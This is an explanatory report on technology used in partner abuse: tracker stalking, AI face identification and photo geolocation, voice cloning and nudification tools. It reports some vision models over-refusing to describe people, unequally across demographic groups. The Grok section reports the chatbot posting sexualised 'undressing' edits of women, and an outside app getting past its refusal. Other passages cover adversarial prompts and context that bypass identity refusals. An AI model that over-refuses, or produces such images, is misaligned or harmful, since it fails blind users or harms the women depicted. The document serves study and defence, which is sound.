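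In March 2026, Judge Chhabria refused to certify three nationwide classes, according to *Judge Declines To Certify Class Of AirTag ‘Stalking’ Victims Suing Apple* (Mealey's, 2026). He refused because state laws differ and each stalking incident has its own facts. The named plaintiffs also couldn't show that anyone would track them with AirTags again, which they needed to do to seek an order changing Apple's conduct towards the whole class (Top Class Actions, 2026).

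More than 30 people had responded with individual lawsuits by May 2026, and others have sued since. An Oregon woman alleges that her former boyfriend taped an AirTag under her car (Sellers, *Oregon woman sues Apple over ‘AirTag stalking claims*, 2026) and that she never received a warning (AppleInsider, *AirTag stalking victim says iPhone didn't warn her, so she's suing Apple*, 2026). A suit from October concerns how easily someone can turn the alerts off (AppleInsider, *AirTag lawsuit challenges how easily tracking alerts can be disabled*, 2026). None of Chhabria's rulings decided whether Apple had done enough. Individual suits may fit these facts better than a class action, but each plaintiff now has to prove separately that a better safeguard would have prevented the harm.

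### Apple and Google agree on a signal

In May 2024 Apple and Google introduced alerts that work on both iPhones with iOS 17.5 or later and Android phones with version 6.0 or later. Tags that follow the joint specification broadcast in a common format, so a phone no longer needs a separate app for each brand. Each broadcast identifies the company whose network the tag uses, and a single bit shows whether the tag is near its owner.

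This was an improvement, especially for Android users, who no longer had to suspect a tracker to find one. In the *AirCatch* trials, Android phones detected AirTags and iPhones detected tags on Google's network.

The agreement was possible largely because Apple and Google write the software for nearly all smartphones, so they could protect most people without first persuading every rival. A tag also has to broadcast a signal to strangers' phones to be useful to its owner, and the alerts could rely on that same signal. Apps that detect nearby smart glasses similarly rely on the glasses' Bluetooth signals. Bad publicity and the lawsuits probably gave both companies another reason to cooperate.

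Altered or non-compliant trackers can still escape the alerts, and it is hard to establish which makers comply. *A Tale of Three Location Trackers* lists AirTag, Samsung's SmartTag, Tile, Chipolo, Eufy and Pebblebee as supporting the specification. But neither Apple's nor Google's alerts detected the Samsung and Tile tags in the *AirCatch* trials, and Google's also missed other makers' tags on Apple's network. These test results are better evidence of protection than a list of supporters. The June 2026 version of the specification may partly explain the gap. It assigns network numbers to Apple, Google, Samsung and Amazon, but includes only Apple's and Google's addresses for the service that gives a phone the details to show in an alert.

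The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, set up a working group to turn the companies' draft into a standard open to any maker. The group's charter, *Detecting Unwanted Location Trackers (dult)*, calls for it to consult experts on gender-based violence and find ways to keep non-compliant tags off the tracking networks. Delano and colleagues' threat model is part of this effort, and one of its three authors works at the National Network to End Domestic Violence, an American charity.

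The group planned to submit the standard by July 2025 but missed the date. By April 2026 its drafts on how tags should behave and how phones should find them had both expired, according to the IETF's list of documents. The group updated its threat model in August, but that document describes the problem and doesn't tell makers what to build. Apple and Google's own draft has no formal standing as an internet standard and is due to expire on 27 December 2026 unless they renew it. For now, the protection depends on Apple and Google continuing to cooperate and on other makers choosing to follow them.

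## 2023 to 2026: AI assistants that can name a person or a place from a photograph

An abuser who can't hide a tracker in a survivor's car may still see photographs that she or her friends post online. Since 2023 he has been able to show them to a general-purpose AI assistant such as ChatGPT. These assistants run on vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures as well as text. The same model that reads a menu aloud for a blind person may be able to identify someone from their face or work out where a photo was taken. Developers have set much firmer limits on naming people than on naming places.

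### OpenAI's decision about faces

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the model behind its first image features, in 2022. It could recognise famous people, such as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, because its training data contained many pictures of them. It couldn't recognise people with few pictures online, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*. This limit made it much weaker than a face search engine.

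OpenAI still decided that the public version should refuse to identify anyone. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), the safety document for the release, lists the requests the model should decline, including naming a person in a photo, judging whether two photos show the same person, and stating someone's age or race. The model should also decline to guess at things a picture can't show, such as which of two people is more dangerous. That rule could keep it from telling a jealous man whether his partner and her colleague look like a couple.

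The refusal to name people protects a survivor less than it seems to, because her abuser already knows who she is. It mainly protects people he doesn't know, such as a new partner or the friend she is staying with. GPT-4 would rarely have recognised them anyway, but a wrong name is as dangerous as a false match in a face search.

### What blind users lost

Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind people, began testing GPT-4's image descriptions in March 2023 with nearly 200 users. By September it had 16,000 testers, who asked for about 25,000 descriptions a day. Testers repeatedly said they wanted to know what people looked like, including themselves, those they met and those in social media posts. One was grateful for descriptions of relatives who had died.

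During the test OpenAI began blurring faces before the model saw them. Blurring is a strong safeguard because the model never receives the facial details, but it also hides expressions such as a smile. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called the result frustrating and disappointing, and stressed that the organisation was asking for faces to be described, not identified. A week later OpenAI said it was working on a way to describe people without naming them, and that it hoped blind users might someday be able to identify people "just like sighted people do".

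One compromise would be an app that recognises only friends who have agreed to let it store their faces, since false matches are very rare in such a small collection. An abuser could still pressure his partner into agreeing, so the app would need to let her withdraw her consent easily and without his knowing.

Some models refuse even to describe people. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models and found that four refused at most 2.2% of the time. Qwen2-VL refused between 35% and 51% of the time, depending on the demographic group of the person pictured, and Phi-3.5-Vision between 49% and 65%. Both refused most often when the person was Asian. Both models are old, but the result shows how a clumsy privacy rule can deprive blind users of ordinary information, and do so unequally. In an example from *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?* (2026), a model asked to identify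 a person in costume declined but offered to discuss the costume and the setting, which is closer to what Be My Eyes wanted.

### How a model learns to refuse

Developers usually add refusals in post-training, which follows the main training. They collect requests the model should refuse, pair each with the answer they want, and train the model on the pairs until it responds to similar requests in a similar way. To stop guesses about people's character, for example, OpenAI used requests from testers who had tried to provoke bad answers. Staff reviewed the examples, in which the desired reply was "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The model has to learn from the picture and the words together, because "Who is this?" is a harmless question when the picture shows a statue.

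OpenAI's later reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The company trained them to consider its safety rules during those steps, which should help them handle requests that don't resemble any training example.

Post-training changes how a model responds but doesn't necessarily erase what it learned about faces, so an unusual request may still produce a name. Developers can also add written instructions that the user doesn't see. In 2024 Anthropic's instructions told its model Claude to respond "as if it is completely face blind", according to Willison (2024). Willison wondered whether software developers who used Claude without those instructions would find it better at recognising faces.

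A model that ignores faces can still identify someone from a caption, a conference badge or the name on a football shirt. Preventing models from reading such text would usually be a mistake, since reading text is one of the things blind users need most. Anthropic's 2024 instructions also let Claude discuss a person whom the user had named, as long as it didn't confirm that the picture showed that person. *Contextual Identity Laundering*, a post on the forum LessWrong about pictures of five public figures, reports that context and web search can produce a name despite a model's refusal to identify people by their faces. A developer could forbid the model to name any private individual, however it learned the name. The model would then have to judge who counts as private, which is hard from a photo of someone at a book signing.

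### How often the refusals hold

For its 2023 tests, OpenAI used public collections of photos of celebrities and members of Congress, plus pictures of employees to represent less public people. The model refused more than 98% of requests to identify someone, and its rate of correct identifications fell to zero. Zero accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model refuses, because a model that gives only wrong names would also score zero. *MultiPriv* (2025), a test of how well models connect personal information to individuals, counts any attempted answer as a failure to refuse, even an incorrect one.

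OpenAI (2025) later published results for three reasoning models. It tried ordinary requests and adversarial ones, which are designed to get past the refusal.

| Model | Safe responses to ordinary requests | Safe responses to adversarial requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 100% | 77% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 88% |
| o3 | 100% | 95% |

Nearly one in four adversarial requests got past o1, compared with one in 20 for o3. This is an improvement, but a persistent user can try more than once. If five attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got through would be 73% for o1 (1 − 0.77⁵) and 23% for o3 (1 − 0.95⁵). One person's attempts probably resemble each other, so these figures are likely too high.

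OpenAI graded its own models, and the 2025 document doesn't describe the photos or the adversarial requests. It also doesn't report how many of the names were correct. For a private person with few pictures online, most of the names would probably be wrong.

### What the written rules cover

Anthropic has the more explicit rule on faces. Its current guide for software developers, *Vision*, states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images". Its *Usage Policy* also bans facial recognition, tracking people without their consent, and locating people from anonymous activity in order to harass or surveil them. The company may suspend users who break these rules.

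OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a broader rule that the assistant must not give out private or sensitive information about people "even if the information is available somewhere online". The examples in the October 2025 edition, which OpenAI has since reorganised, concern phone numbers and home addresses. The assistant may look up a mayor's office number but should refuse to give her personal number.

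Both sets of rules have gaps in how they protect partners. Anthropic's ban on tracking doesn't apply to people who have agreed to it. This exception is reasonable for most apps, but unlike Google Play's rule for monitoring apps, it could allow someone to track a partner who agreed out of fear.

The 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* tells the assistant to refuse when a user reveals an illicit purpose. Otherwise it should usually assume good intentions, and it should never question users about their motives to decide whether to help. This spares ordinary users from having to explain themselves, but a man who uploads a picture of a street and asks only where it is gives the assistant little reason to refuse, unless earlier messages reveal a controlling relationship.

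### Two ways to locate a photograph

Phones often store coordinates in the photo file, but social networks may remove them during upload, according to PetaPixel's *GeoSpy is an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* (2025). Anthropic states that Claude doesn't receive this metadata. Without coordinates, a model has to infer the location from what the picture shows.

Specialised models learn from large collections of photos with known locations. Some divide the world into cells and estimate how likely a photo is to have come from each one. Others turn the photo into an embedding and look for the most similar reference photos, much as a face search engine does with faces. PIGEON, which researchers at Stanford University released in 2023, does both. It first chooses likely cells, then uses reference photos to refine the answer.

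A general vision-language model can estimate where a photograph was taken by linking visible clues, such as the language on a sign, the style of a roof or a type of tree, to particular countries. It can explain its answer and take account of facts the user adds. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, can enlarge part of a picture and search the web while it reasons. In *Learning to Wander* (2026), a method that made models examine a scene step by step reduced the distance error by 138.5 km for o3 and by 55.8 km for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

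### Accuracy since 2023

Researchers usually report either the median error or the share of photos that a system places within a certain distance of the true location. The table gives results on Im2GPS3k, a standard set of about 3,000 photos. The first two rows come from *SpotAgent* (2026) and the rest from *Skill-Conditioned Visual Geolocation for Vision-Language Models* (2026).

| System | Within 25 km | Within 200 km | Within 750 km |
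|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-match search, 2017 | 19.4% | 26.9% | 38.9% |
| PIGEON | 36.7% | 53.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.8% | 48.8% | 62.2% |
| Qwen-3-VL-30B | 36.4% | 50.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 20.7% | 23.6% | 26.8% |

On this test, the general models roughly matched PIGEON at short range and did worse at long range. This is still a large change in who can work out where a photograph was taken, because GPT-5.2 is an everyday assistant not designed for that task.

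Gemini placed only 29.2% of the photos within 2,000 km, but 18.5% within 10 km, so almost two thirds of the guesses that were within 2,000 km were also within 10 km. The most likely explanation for this odd pattern is that Gemini often gave no usable answer, perhaps because it refused or used the wrong format, and was very accurate when it did answer.

In *GeoAgent* (2026), where models could move through street-level imagery before guessing, Gemini 3.0 Flash had a median error of 5 km and named the right city 50.1% of the time, compared with 995.9 km and 7.1% for humans. An abuser with one photo can't explore the surrounding streets this way, so the test overstates what he could learn. Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested models on single Street View images they hadn't seen before in *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, and many general models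 had median errors below 300 km.

Some of Gemini's guesses in *GeoAgent* were thousands of kilometres off, which raised its mean error to more than 900 km even though its median error was 5 km. An abuser who gets one answer can't easily tell whether it is accurate.

A guess that is accurate to within 25 km is too coarse to locate a house, since a circle of that radius covers about 2,000 square kilometres (π × 25²), enough to hold a large city and its suburbs. But for a survivor who has moved across the country, the name of the city may be what she is trying to hide. These tests used smaller or older models than the best assistants on sale in late 2026, which can probably do better.

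Refusals by the big companies wouldn't remove the ability. The open-weight model Qwen-3-VL-30B performed nearly as well as GPT-5.2. In *GeoAgent*, the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B named cities more accurately than Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small hosted model.

### How an ordinary picture narrows the search

Suppose a survivor moves to a new town, and a colleague posts a picture of her standing by a window at an office party. Nobody has written where the party is, and her abuser knows only that she is still in a region with 1,200 towns.

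| Information | Share of towns that fit | Towns left |
|---|---|---|
| Language on a shop sign | 1 in 3 | 400 |
| Local building stone | 1 in 10 | 40 |
| Tram wires above the street | 1 in 10 | 4 |
| Her cousin lives near one of the four, as her abuser knows | 1 in 4 | 1 |

No single clue identifies the town. A stranger using the same model would be left with four possible towns, but an abusive partner or ex-partner can pick the right one from what he already knows about the victim, so even a fairly vague answer can be dangerous.

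The method is also error-prone. If the model reads each of the three visible clues correctly 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it reads all three correctly only 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). In the other 27% of cases, the correct town may be missing from the list. The table's estimate is also accurate only if the clues are unrelated. If most towns with that building stone also have trams, the tram wires narrow the search much less than the table shows.

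### GeoSpy and requests to find women

The clearest reports of attempted misuse concern GeoSpy, a specialised service made by Graylark Technologies, a small company in Boston. *AI-enabled geolocation* (Silverman, 2025) reports that Dan Heinen, an AI engineer at a defence company, built it as a side project with his twin brothers and announced it on Reddit in about 2023. Heinen told Silverman that using a general language model for the task was "like using a chainsaw to do surgery versus a scalpel". He has a product to sell, however, and the Im2GPS3k results suggest that general models have become fairly precise.

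Members of the public used GeoSpy for months, and some asked for help stalking particular women. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate* reports that the founder pushed back aggressively against these requests. He closed public access after 404 Media contacted him, and by January 2025 the company was marketing the service to police and government agencies.

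The reports show that people wanted to use such a tool to find women, but not whether any of the women were former partners or whether anyone found them. The requests came to light because the men stated their purpose. If they had uploaded only the picture, their intent would have been harder to recognize.

Closing GeoSpy to the public was worthwhile because it appears to be much more precise than the general models. 404 Media's *LAPD Eyes GeoSpy, an AI Tool That Can Geolocate Photos in Seconds* reports that police can use it to identify the exact address where someone took a photo, sometimes even from an indoor picture with no windows. Selling only to police keeps the tool from most abusers, but not from an officer who is abusing his own partner. The company could have restricted access before the stalking requests arrived, since anyone considering how an abuser would use the product would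 have predicted them.

### Answering with a country instead of a street

A model asked where a photo was taken can give a less precise location instead of an exact address or a refusal. In *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on photos that people had sorted into three levels of sensitivity based on what each showed. For the most sensitive photos, the model should reveal nothing more precise than the continent. For the middle level, it may name the country or city, and for the least sensitive, such as photos of a public landmark, it may give the exact place.

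Without any extra control, the four open-weight models in the test chose the right level only 33% to 47% of the time. The table shows the results of applying three remedies to one of them, Qwen3.5-4B.

| Control | Right level | Too precise | Too vague |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3% | 43.6% | 9.1% |
| Written privacy policy | 48.8% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Steering | 58.5% | 30.7% | 10.8% |
| Further training | 64.2% | 13.2% | 22.6% |

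The written policy barely changed this model's answers. With another model, Llama 3.2, the policy reduced overly precise answers from 40.7% to 23.9% but nearly doubled overly vague ones, from 20.6% to 40.7%. Further training protected privacy best but also produced many more vague answers, so a tourist asking about a landmark might be told only which country it is in.

Steering is the researchers' own method. It relies on the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers that the network computes from the picture and the question before it writes anything. The researchers found a direction, *a*, along which these lists vary from pictures that call for an exact answer to those that call for none. For each new request, the software calculates a score:

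*u* = (*h* − *m*) · *a*

Here *h* is the hidden state for the request and *m* is the average over the example pictures. Two cut-offs divide the scores into the three levels. If the score is high, the software adjusts the hidden state while the model writes, to make the answer vaguer. If the score is low, the adjustment makes the answer more detailed. If it is in the middle range, the software makes no adjustment.

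A similar readout of Qwen3.5-4B's hidden states picked the right level 57.6% of the time, compared with 47.3% for its actual answers. The hidden states therefore contained some of the information needed to protect privacy that the answers didn't reflect. A company that runs a model for its customers could add steering without retraining, but an abuser who runs his own copy of an open-weight model could leave it out.

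Even with steering, the model gave overly precise answers for almost a third of the photos. The three levels also depend only on the picture, which is a serious weakness in cases of partner abuse. If a friend photographs a survivor in front of a famous bridge in her new city, the picture may qualify for an exact answer even when the person asking is the man she left.

A stricter service could name only the country whenever an identifiable person appears in the picture. This would protect many survivors from casual searches, but it would frustrate people sorting holiday photos and journalists checking where a video came from. It would also make it harder for a survivor to check, before she posts a picture, whether a model could work out where she lives.

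## 2023 to 2026: Cloned voices and fabricated nude images

An abuser can use old photographs and recordings of a survivor to find her, and he can also use them to fake new ones. He can generate speech she never spoke from a few seconds of her voice, and a nude image from an ordinary clothed photograph. This still depends on perception, because the software must analyse her real voice, face or body to make the result sound or look like her.

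### How the software copies a real person

A voice cloner usually has two parts. The first turns a speech sample into an embedding that captures the sound of the voice but not the words, much as speaker recognition does. The second generates speech from that embedding and a written text. Developers train it on many speakers, so it can imitate voices that were not in its training data. By March 2025, a few seconds of speech were enough for a realistic copy, according to JikGuard's *Most AI voice cloning tools aren't safe from scammers, Consumer Reports finds* (2025). A former partner could therefore clone someone's voice from a single saved voicemail.

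A nudification tool turns a photo of a clothed person into a nude one. It first locates the body and identifies which parts of the picture are clothing. An image generator then fills those parts with skin and anatomy that match the pose and lighting. The result shows the person's real face on a body generated from patterns in the training pictures. According to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), DeepNude, an undressing app from 2019, couldn't produce images of men because its training pictures showed only women. Face-swap apps get a similar result by putting a person's face on a nude picture of somebody else.

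A fabricated nude image does not show the survivor's real body, but her employer or parents may not realise that, and it can humiliate her even if they do.

### Whether cloning services ask the speaker

In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports published a test of six voice-cloning companies. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concluded that four of them failed to take basic steps against cloning a voice without permission. NBC Miami reported what each company required:

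| Service | Evidence of consent |
|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | The customer ticks a box saying that the speaker agreed |
| Resemble AI | Somebody records the voice live |
| Descript | The speaker records a specific statement of consent |

A consent check is a model-level safeguard, a limit built into a model or the service that runs it. A checkbox does not stop anyone willing to lie, and the testers easily got past Resemble AI's check. A spoken statement is much better, because the service can compare the voice in it with the voice in the sample and refuse if the embeddings are too far apart. That should stop many abusers who have only old voicemails. It does less for a survivor who still lives with her abuser, because he can make her read the statement aloud.

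Consumer Reports argued that companies with very weak safeguards may already be breaking consumer-protection law. Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’* reported that ElevenLabs was forming a partnership with Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company. Detection can help after someone has cloned a voice, but it doesn't replace asking for the speaker's consent first. The test is well over a year old, so individual services may have changed their checks.

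The misuse Consumer Reports describes consists of scams in which criminals imitated relatives in distress, celebrities and politicians. An abuser could use the same method to fake a threatening voicemail from the survivor and play it at a custody hearing. He could also claim, without using any software, that a genuine recording of his own threats is a clone.

A court that relied on a voice-clone detector would have to allow for false alarms. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of every 1,000 recordings offered as evidence are clones, and that a detector catches 95% of clones but wrongly flags 5% of genuine recordings. It would flag 19 clones (20 × 0.95) and 49 genuine recordings (980 × 0.05), so only 28% of the flagged recordings would be fake. The genuine recordings it flagged might include a survivor's best evidence.

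### Nudification as a business

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 nudification websites in July 2024. The researchers got the sites' names from charities and from "top apps" articles found through ordinary Google searches. They went through each site as a customer would, from the home page to the option of deleting an account. They uploaded no photographs for ethical reasons, so the study records what the sites advertise but not how well they work.

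Nineteen of the 20 sites specialised in making nude images of women. Only half mentioned that the customer should have the pictured person's consent, and fewer asked the customer to confirm it. Half of the sites also offered to show the person in a sexual act. Five sold their best customers an API, which lets other developers build the function into their own products. Closing one site may therefore leave several others running on the same generator, but investigators who find the supplier may be able to close several at once.

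The sites have a large audience, but its growth is harder to establish. The figures below come from two Institute for Strategic Dialogue publications: *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), which quotes the 2023 count from the research company Graphika, and *The ecosystem of nonconsensual intimate deepfake tools online*.

| Period | Sites counted | Visitors or visits per month |
|---|---|---|
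| 2023 | 34 | 24 million |
| May 2025 | 31 | Almost 21 million |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 | 40 million |

The institute believes the market has grown since 2023. It may have, but the latest count covers more than five times as many sites, and the two smaller counts found similar traffic. The counts also include a person who visits three sites three times. Most services give away a few pictures, and some then charge as little as $1 per picture.

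A quarter of the visits to the ten busiest sites came from unpaid search results, compared with about 3% from display ads. When the institute asked six AI chatbots for a list of nudification apps, all six refused. But the three most used search engines in Britain returned links to such apps on the first page, so people refused by a chatbot could still find them by searching.

### How many of the targets are partners

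In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) identified 24,105 fabricated sexual images and videos on the anonymous forum 4chan. People who weren't celebrities made up 55.8% of the targets, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of the difference is probably due to the choice of sites, because the earlier studies looked at nudification platforms and collections of models, where celebrities may always have been more common.

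Some of the private individuals are current or former partners. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue collected 109,972 posts about fabricated intimate images from more than 30 platforms and found 45 that named "my girlfriend" as the target and 30 that named "my ex". The share is tiny, but the collection includes a lot of news and general discussion, and a man may post his former wife's picture without saying who she is.

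Britain's Revenge Porn Helpline advises adults whose intimate images someone has shared or threatened to share. It received 63 reports of shared synthetic sexual images in 2025 and 58 in 2024, according to Mortimer's *Revenge Porn Helpline Annual Report 2025*. The 2025 total is equal to about 1.4% of the helpline's 4,390 direct contacts by phone or email, almost the same share as the year before. Among women who contacted the helpline about any kind of intimate-image abuse and could identify the person responsible, 53.2% named a current or former partner. The helpline does not give this breakdown for synthetic images.

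Mortimer warns that 63 is far below the real number, because many victims never learn that an image exists. She is surely right about pictures that men trade on forums. Her explanation is weaker when an abuser wants to frighten or shame a survivor, since he has to show the image to her or to people she knows. In those cases, the count is more likely low because many partners already have real intimate pictures. Nearly 12% of the women who contacted the helpline were facing threats to share images, and 30% had already had images shared.

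Fabrication helps an abuser most when he has no nude pictures of the survivor, perhaps because she never let him take any. Refusing to be photographed, or making him delete everything when she left, used to protect her fairly well, but now he can fabricate a nude image if he has a holiday photo of her.

### Grok in January 2026

Grok is an AI chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. Around the end of December 2025, large numbers of users began replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to undress the women or put them in transparent bikinis. Grok posted the edited pictures in reply, where the women and their followers could see them. A man who wanted to humiliate his former partner could therefore create such a picture and show it to her followers without using a separate app.

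Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cites estimates that Grok produced millions of sexualised images within days. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that 3.5 million people were affected, but she seems to have mistaken a count of images for a count of people, and one woman could appear in dozens of images.

xAI restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January. That was a poor safeguard, since an abuser can pay, although a payment does leave a record. On 14 January the company added limits on "undressing" edits. Later checks give a mixed picture:

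- The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Grok seemed to have stopped producing the images on X. Users kept asking, with more than 33,000 posts in February and 15,000 in March requesting changes to a woman's clothes or appearance.
- Sexualised images that Grok had made in December were still on X in late March.
- The criminologist Lisa Sugiura, writing with Jason Nurse, noted that the limits appeared to cover only certain countries and certain users.
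- In April, testers at the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, found that Grok's own phone apps refused to undress a woman. Another developer's app that used Grok to edit pictures did it when they asked for her "topless".

The developer of that other app told the testers he hadn't known Grok could produce such images, and said he had tightened its moderation settings. His answer suggests that xAI had built at least some of its limits into its own products and let outside developers set their own. xAI could have applied the same refusal to every customer.

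In November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, over its handling of sexualised images on Grok, according to Sherman.

### Removals from the app stores

Apple and Google ban nudification apps and most apps that secretly monitor a partner. The ban on nudification should be easier to enforce, because a reviewer can upload a picture of a clothed, computer-generated woman and check whether the app returns a nude image.

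The Tech Transparency Project audited the Apple and Google app stores for nudify apps twice. Campaign for Accountability's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores* (2026) announced the first results in January. For the second audit, *Dangerous by Design*, testers typed seven search terms into each store in April and tried the top ten results for each term. In July, San Francisco's city attorney demanded the removal of further apps, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026).

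| 2026 | Apple's store | Google Play | Removals that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 47 apps | 55 apps | More than two dozen from each store |
| April | 18 of 46 apps tested | 20 of 49 apps tested | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |
| July | 8 apps | 5 apps | 3 by Apple within days |

Apple said in January that it had removed 28 apps and later restored two after their developers changed them, but the watchdog could confirm only 24 removals, according to Particle.news' *Apple and Google Begin Removing AI ‘Nudify’ Apps*. Restoring a changed app is reasonable if someone retests it. Two apps from the January list no longer produced nudes by April but still put women in bikinis.

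The stores also promoted the kinds of apps they banned. In April the first result for three of the searches in Apple's store was an advertisement for an app that could undress women, and Apple sells those advertisements itself. Google showed a row of sponsored apps, many of them openly pornographic. Both stores also suggested search terms that led to more such apps. On Facebook and Instagram, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found the same advertisement for a nudification tool more than 600 times between April and July 2025, although Meta, which owns both networks, had promised to act against such promotion.

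The institute searched both stores in March 2026 using common terms for these apps and found many. In June the same searches returned nothing. The stores had evidently acted against apps advertised as nudifiers, but apps with innocent names remained. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes how researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities tested 155 face-swap apps, most of them marketed as fun. The researchers could make nude images with 109 of the apps, and another 16 blocked only some attempts.

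In October the watchdog used test accounts for a 13-year-old boy to reach 135 apps. Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) puts their downloads at 5.5 billion and their revenue at $3.9 billion. Sherman describes the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's income, but it is the apps' revenue, of which the stores take a share. Both totals may overstate how much the apps are used to make nude images. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) points out that the list includes apps that only add bikinis or lingerie. The billions of downloads suggest that it also includes popular photo editors that most people use for something else.

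The same audit found that apps kept working on the test phones after the app stores had removed them. Removal stops new customers but doesn't take the tool away from an abuser who already has it.

Apple rewrote its guidelines in October to ban nudification explicitly, including in apps that hide the feature inside an ordinary photo editor. Two weeks later, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that researchers had found a network of over 400 apps and websites that looked harmless and revealed a deepfake tool only after installation. Apple removed 19 of the network's apps, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026). The stores would have to test apps again on ordinary customers' phones, as the watchdog did, because testing them once before they go on sale isn't enough.

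San Francisco's letters may give Apple and Google more reason to remove apps that create fake nude images of people. The letters rely on a California law against knowingly facilitating, or recklessly aiding, the creation of deepfake pornography without consent. InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026) reports that the city gave the companies 28 days to respond and warned of civil penalties.

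### Generators outside any store

Store bans have no effect on open-weight models, which many of the people making these images already use. Cui and colleagues attribute 42.7% of the images they found to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to a model called Wan. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) reports that users adapt these models by training them further on pictures of one person, which takes as few as 20 images and a modest computer. A former husband has years of such pictures, while a stranger may struggle to collect 20 good ones of a private individual.

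Researchers have also found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable adapted models that reproduce real people, mostly on a few marketplaces. Removing them from those marketplaces would help celebrities more than survivors, because an abuser who trains a model on his former partner doesn't need to publish it.

Commercial sites are easier to disrupt. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that Cloudflare handled traffic for about 58% of the 181 sites, probably without knowing what they were. At least 12 groups of sites each shared an operator. Pressure on a few suppliers could therefore interrupt much of the trade, although operators can switch suppliers quickly.

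### What investigators lose and gain

*Traces of Abuse* (Wyss, Turk and colleagues, 2026) examines how generative AI changes the evidence that image abuse leaves behind. In its main example, a man secretly films sex with his partner and posts the video after she ends the relationship. The video shows the flat they shared and perhaps his tattoos, and the file may record when and where he filmed it, so very few people could have made it.

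If he fabricates the video from her public photographs instead, none of that evidence exists, and anyone who has seen her social media could have made it. Similarly, a man who fabricates images instead of taking them covertly doesn't have to stand near a woman or hide a camera in her bathroom, so he leaves no fingerprints and appears on no security footage. In sextortion (demanding money or favours under threat of publishing intimate images), the blackmailer can skip the weeks of online conversation in which he might have revealed his identity.

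Generating an image also creates evidence, such as an account with the service, a payment, the uploaded photograph and a copy on the abuser's phone. But investigators usually need a suspect before they can look for any of it. Wyss and colleagues conclude that the technology helps abusers overall. They base this on invented scenarios, not case files, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Partner abuse is probably less affected than abuse by strangers, because a survivor can often name a suspect at once. The source photograph may also help her if the fabricated picture copies the pose and background of one she sent only to her partner, since that leaves very few suspects. She then has to persuade the police to search his phone. Of 320 people who told the Revenge Porn Helpline that they had gone to the police, 244 (76%) described a bad experience, such as inaction or being blamed. That share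 is discouraging, even though people who were satisfied with the police had less reason to call a helpline.

### New laws in Britain and the United States

Britain has moved quickly from punishing the distribution of intimate images to punishing their creation and the sale of the tools. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue sets out the main steps:

| Conduct | Law | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing an intimate image, real or fabricated, without consent, or threatening to | Online Safety Act 2023 | In force |
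| Creating a fabricated intimate image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to | Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | In force since 6 February 2026 |
| Supplying a nudification tool | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Became law on 29 April 2026 |
| Leaving a reported intimate image online for more than 48 hours | Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Became law on 29 April 2026 |

The offence of creating a fabricated nude image matters most in partner abuse, because it applies even if a man shows the image only to the survivor. However, it doesn't apply if he reasonably believed that she consented, and an abusive husband may well claim that he believed this.

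The American Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish or threaten to publish intimate images without consent, including images made with AI. It doesn't punish someone who only creates such images. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up a process for removing reported images within 48 hours.

It is too early to say whether the British ban on these tools works. On 1 April 2026, four weeks before the ban became law, 163 of the 181 sites the institute examined were accessible from the United Kingdom, and only two of those checked customers' ages properly. Foreign operators will be hard to prosecute, but one of the busiest sites belongs to a company registered in England as well as Belize. The Online Safety Act still doesn't fully cover app stores.

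Removal already works fairly well where platforms cooperate. The helpline reported 20,841 images for people who contacted it in 2025, and websites have taken down over 94% of the images it reported. The 48-hour rule should speed up removals, but the worst offenders are foreign sites that ignore removal requests. About a fifth of the places where the helpline found images were private channels such as email and direct messages, where a survivor may not know whom to ask for removal.

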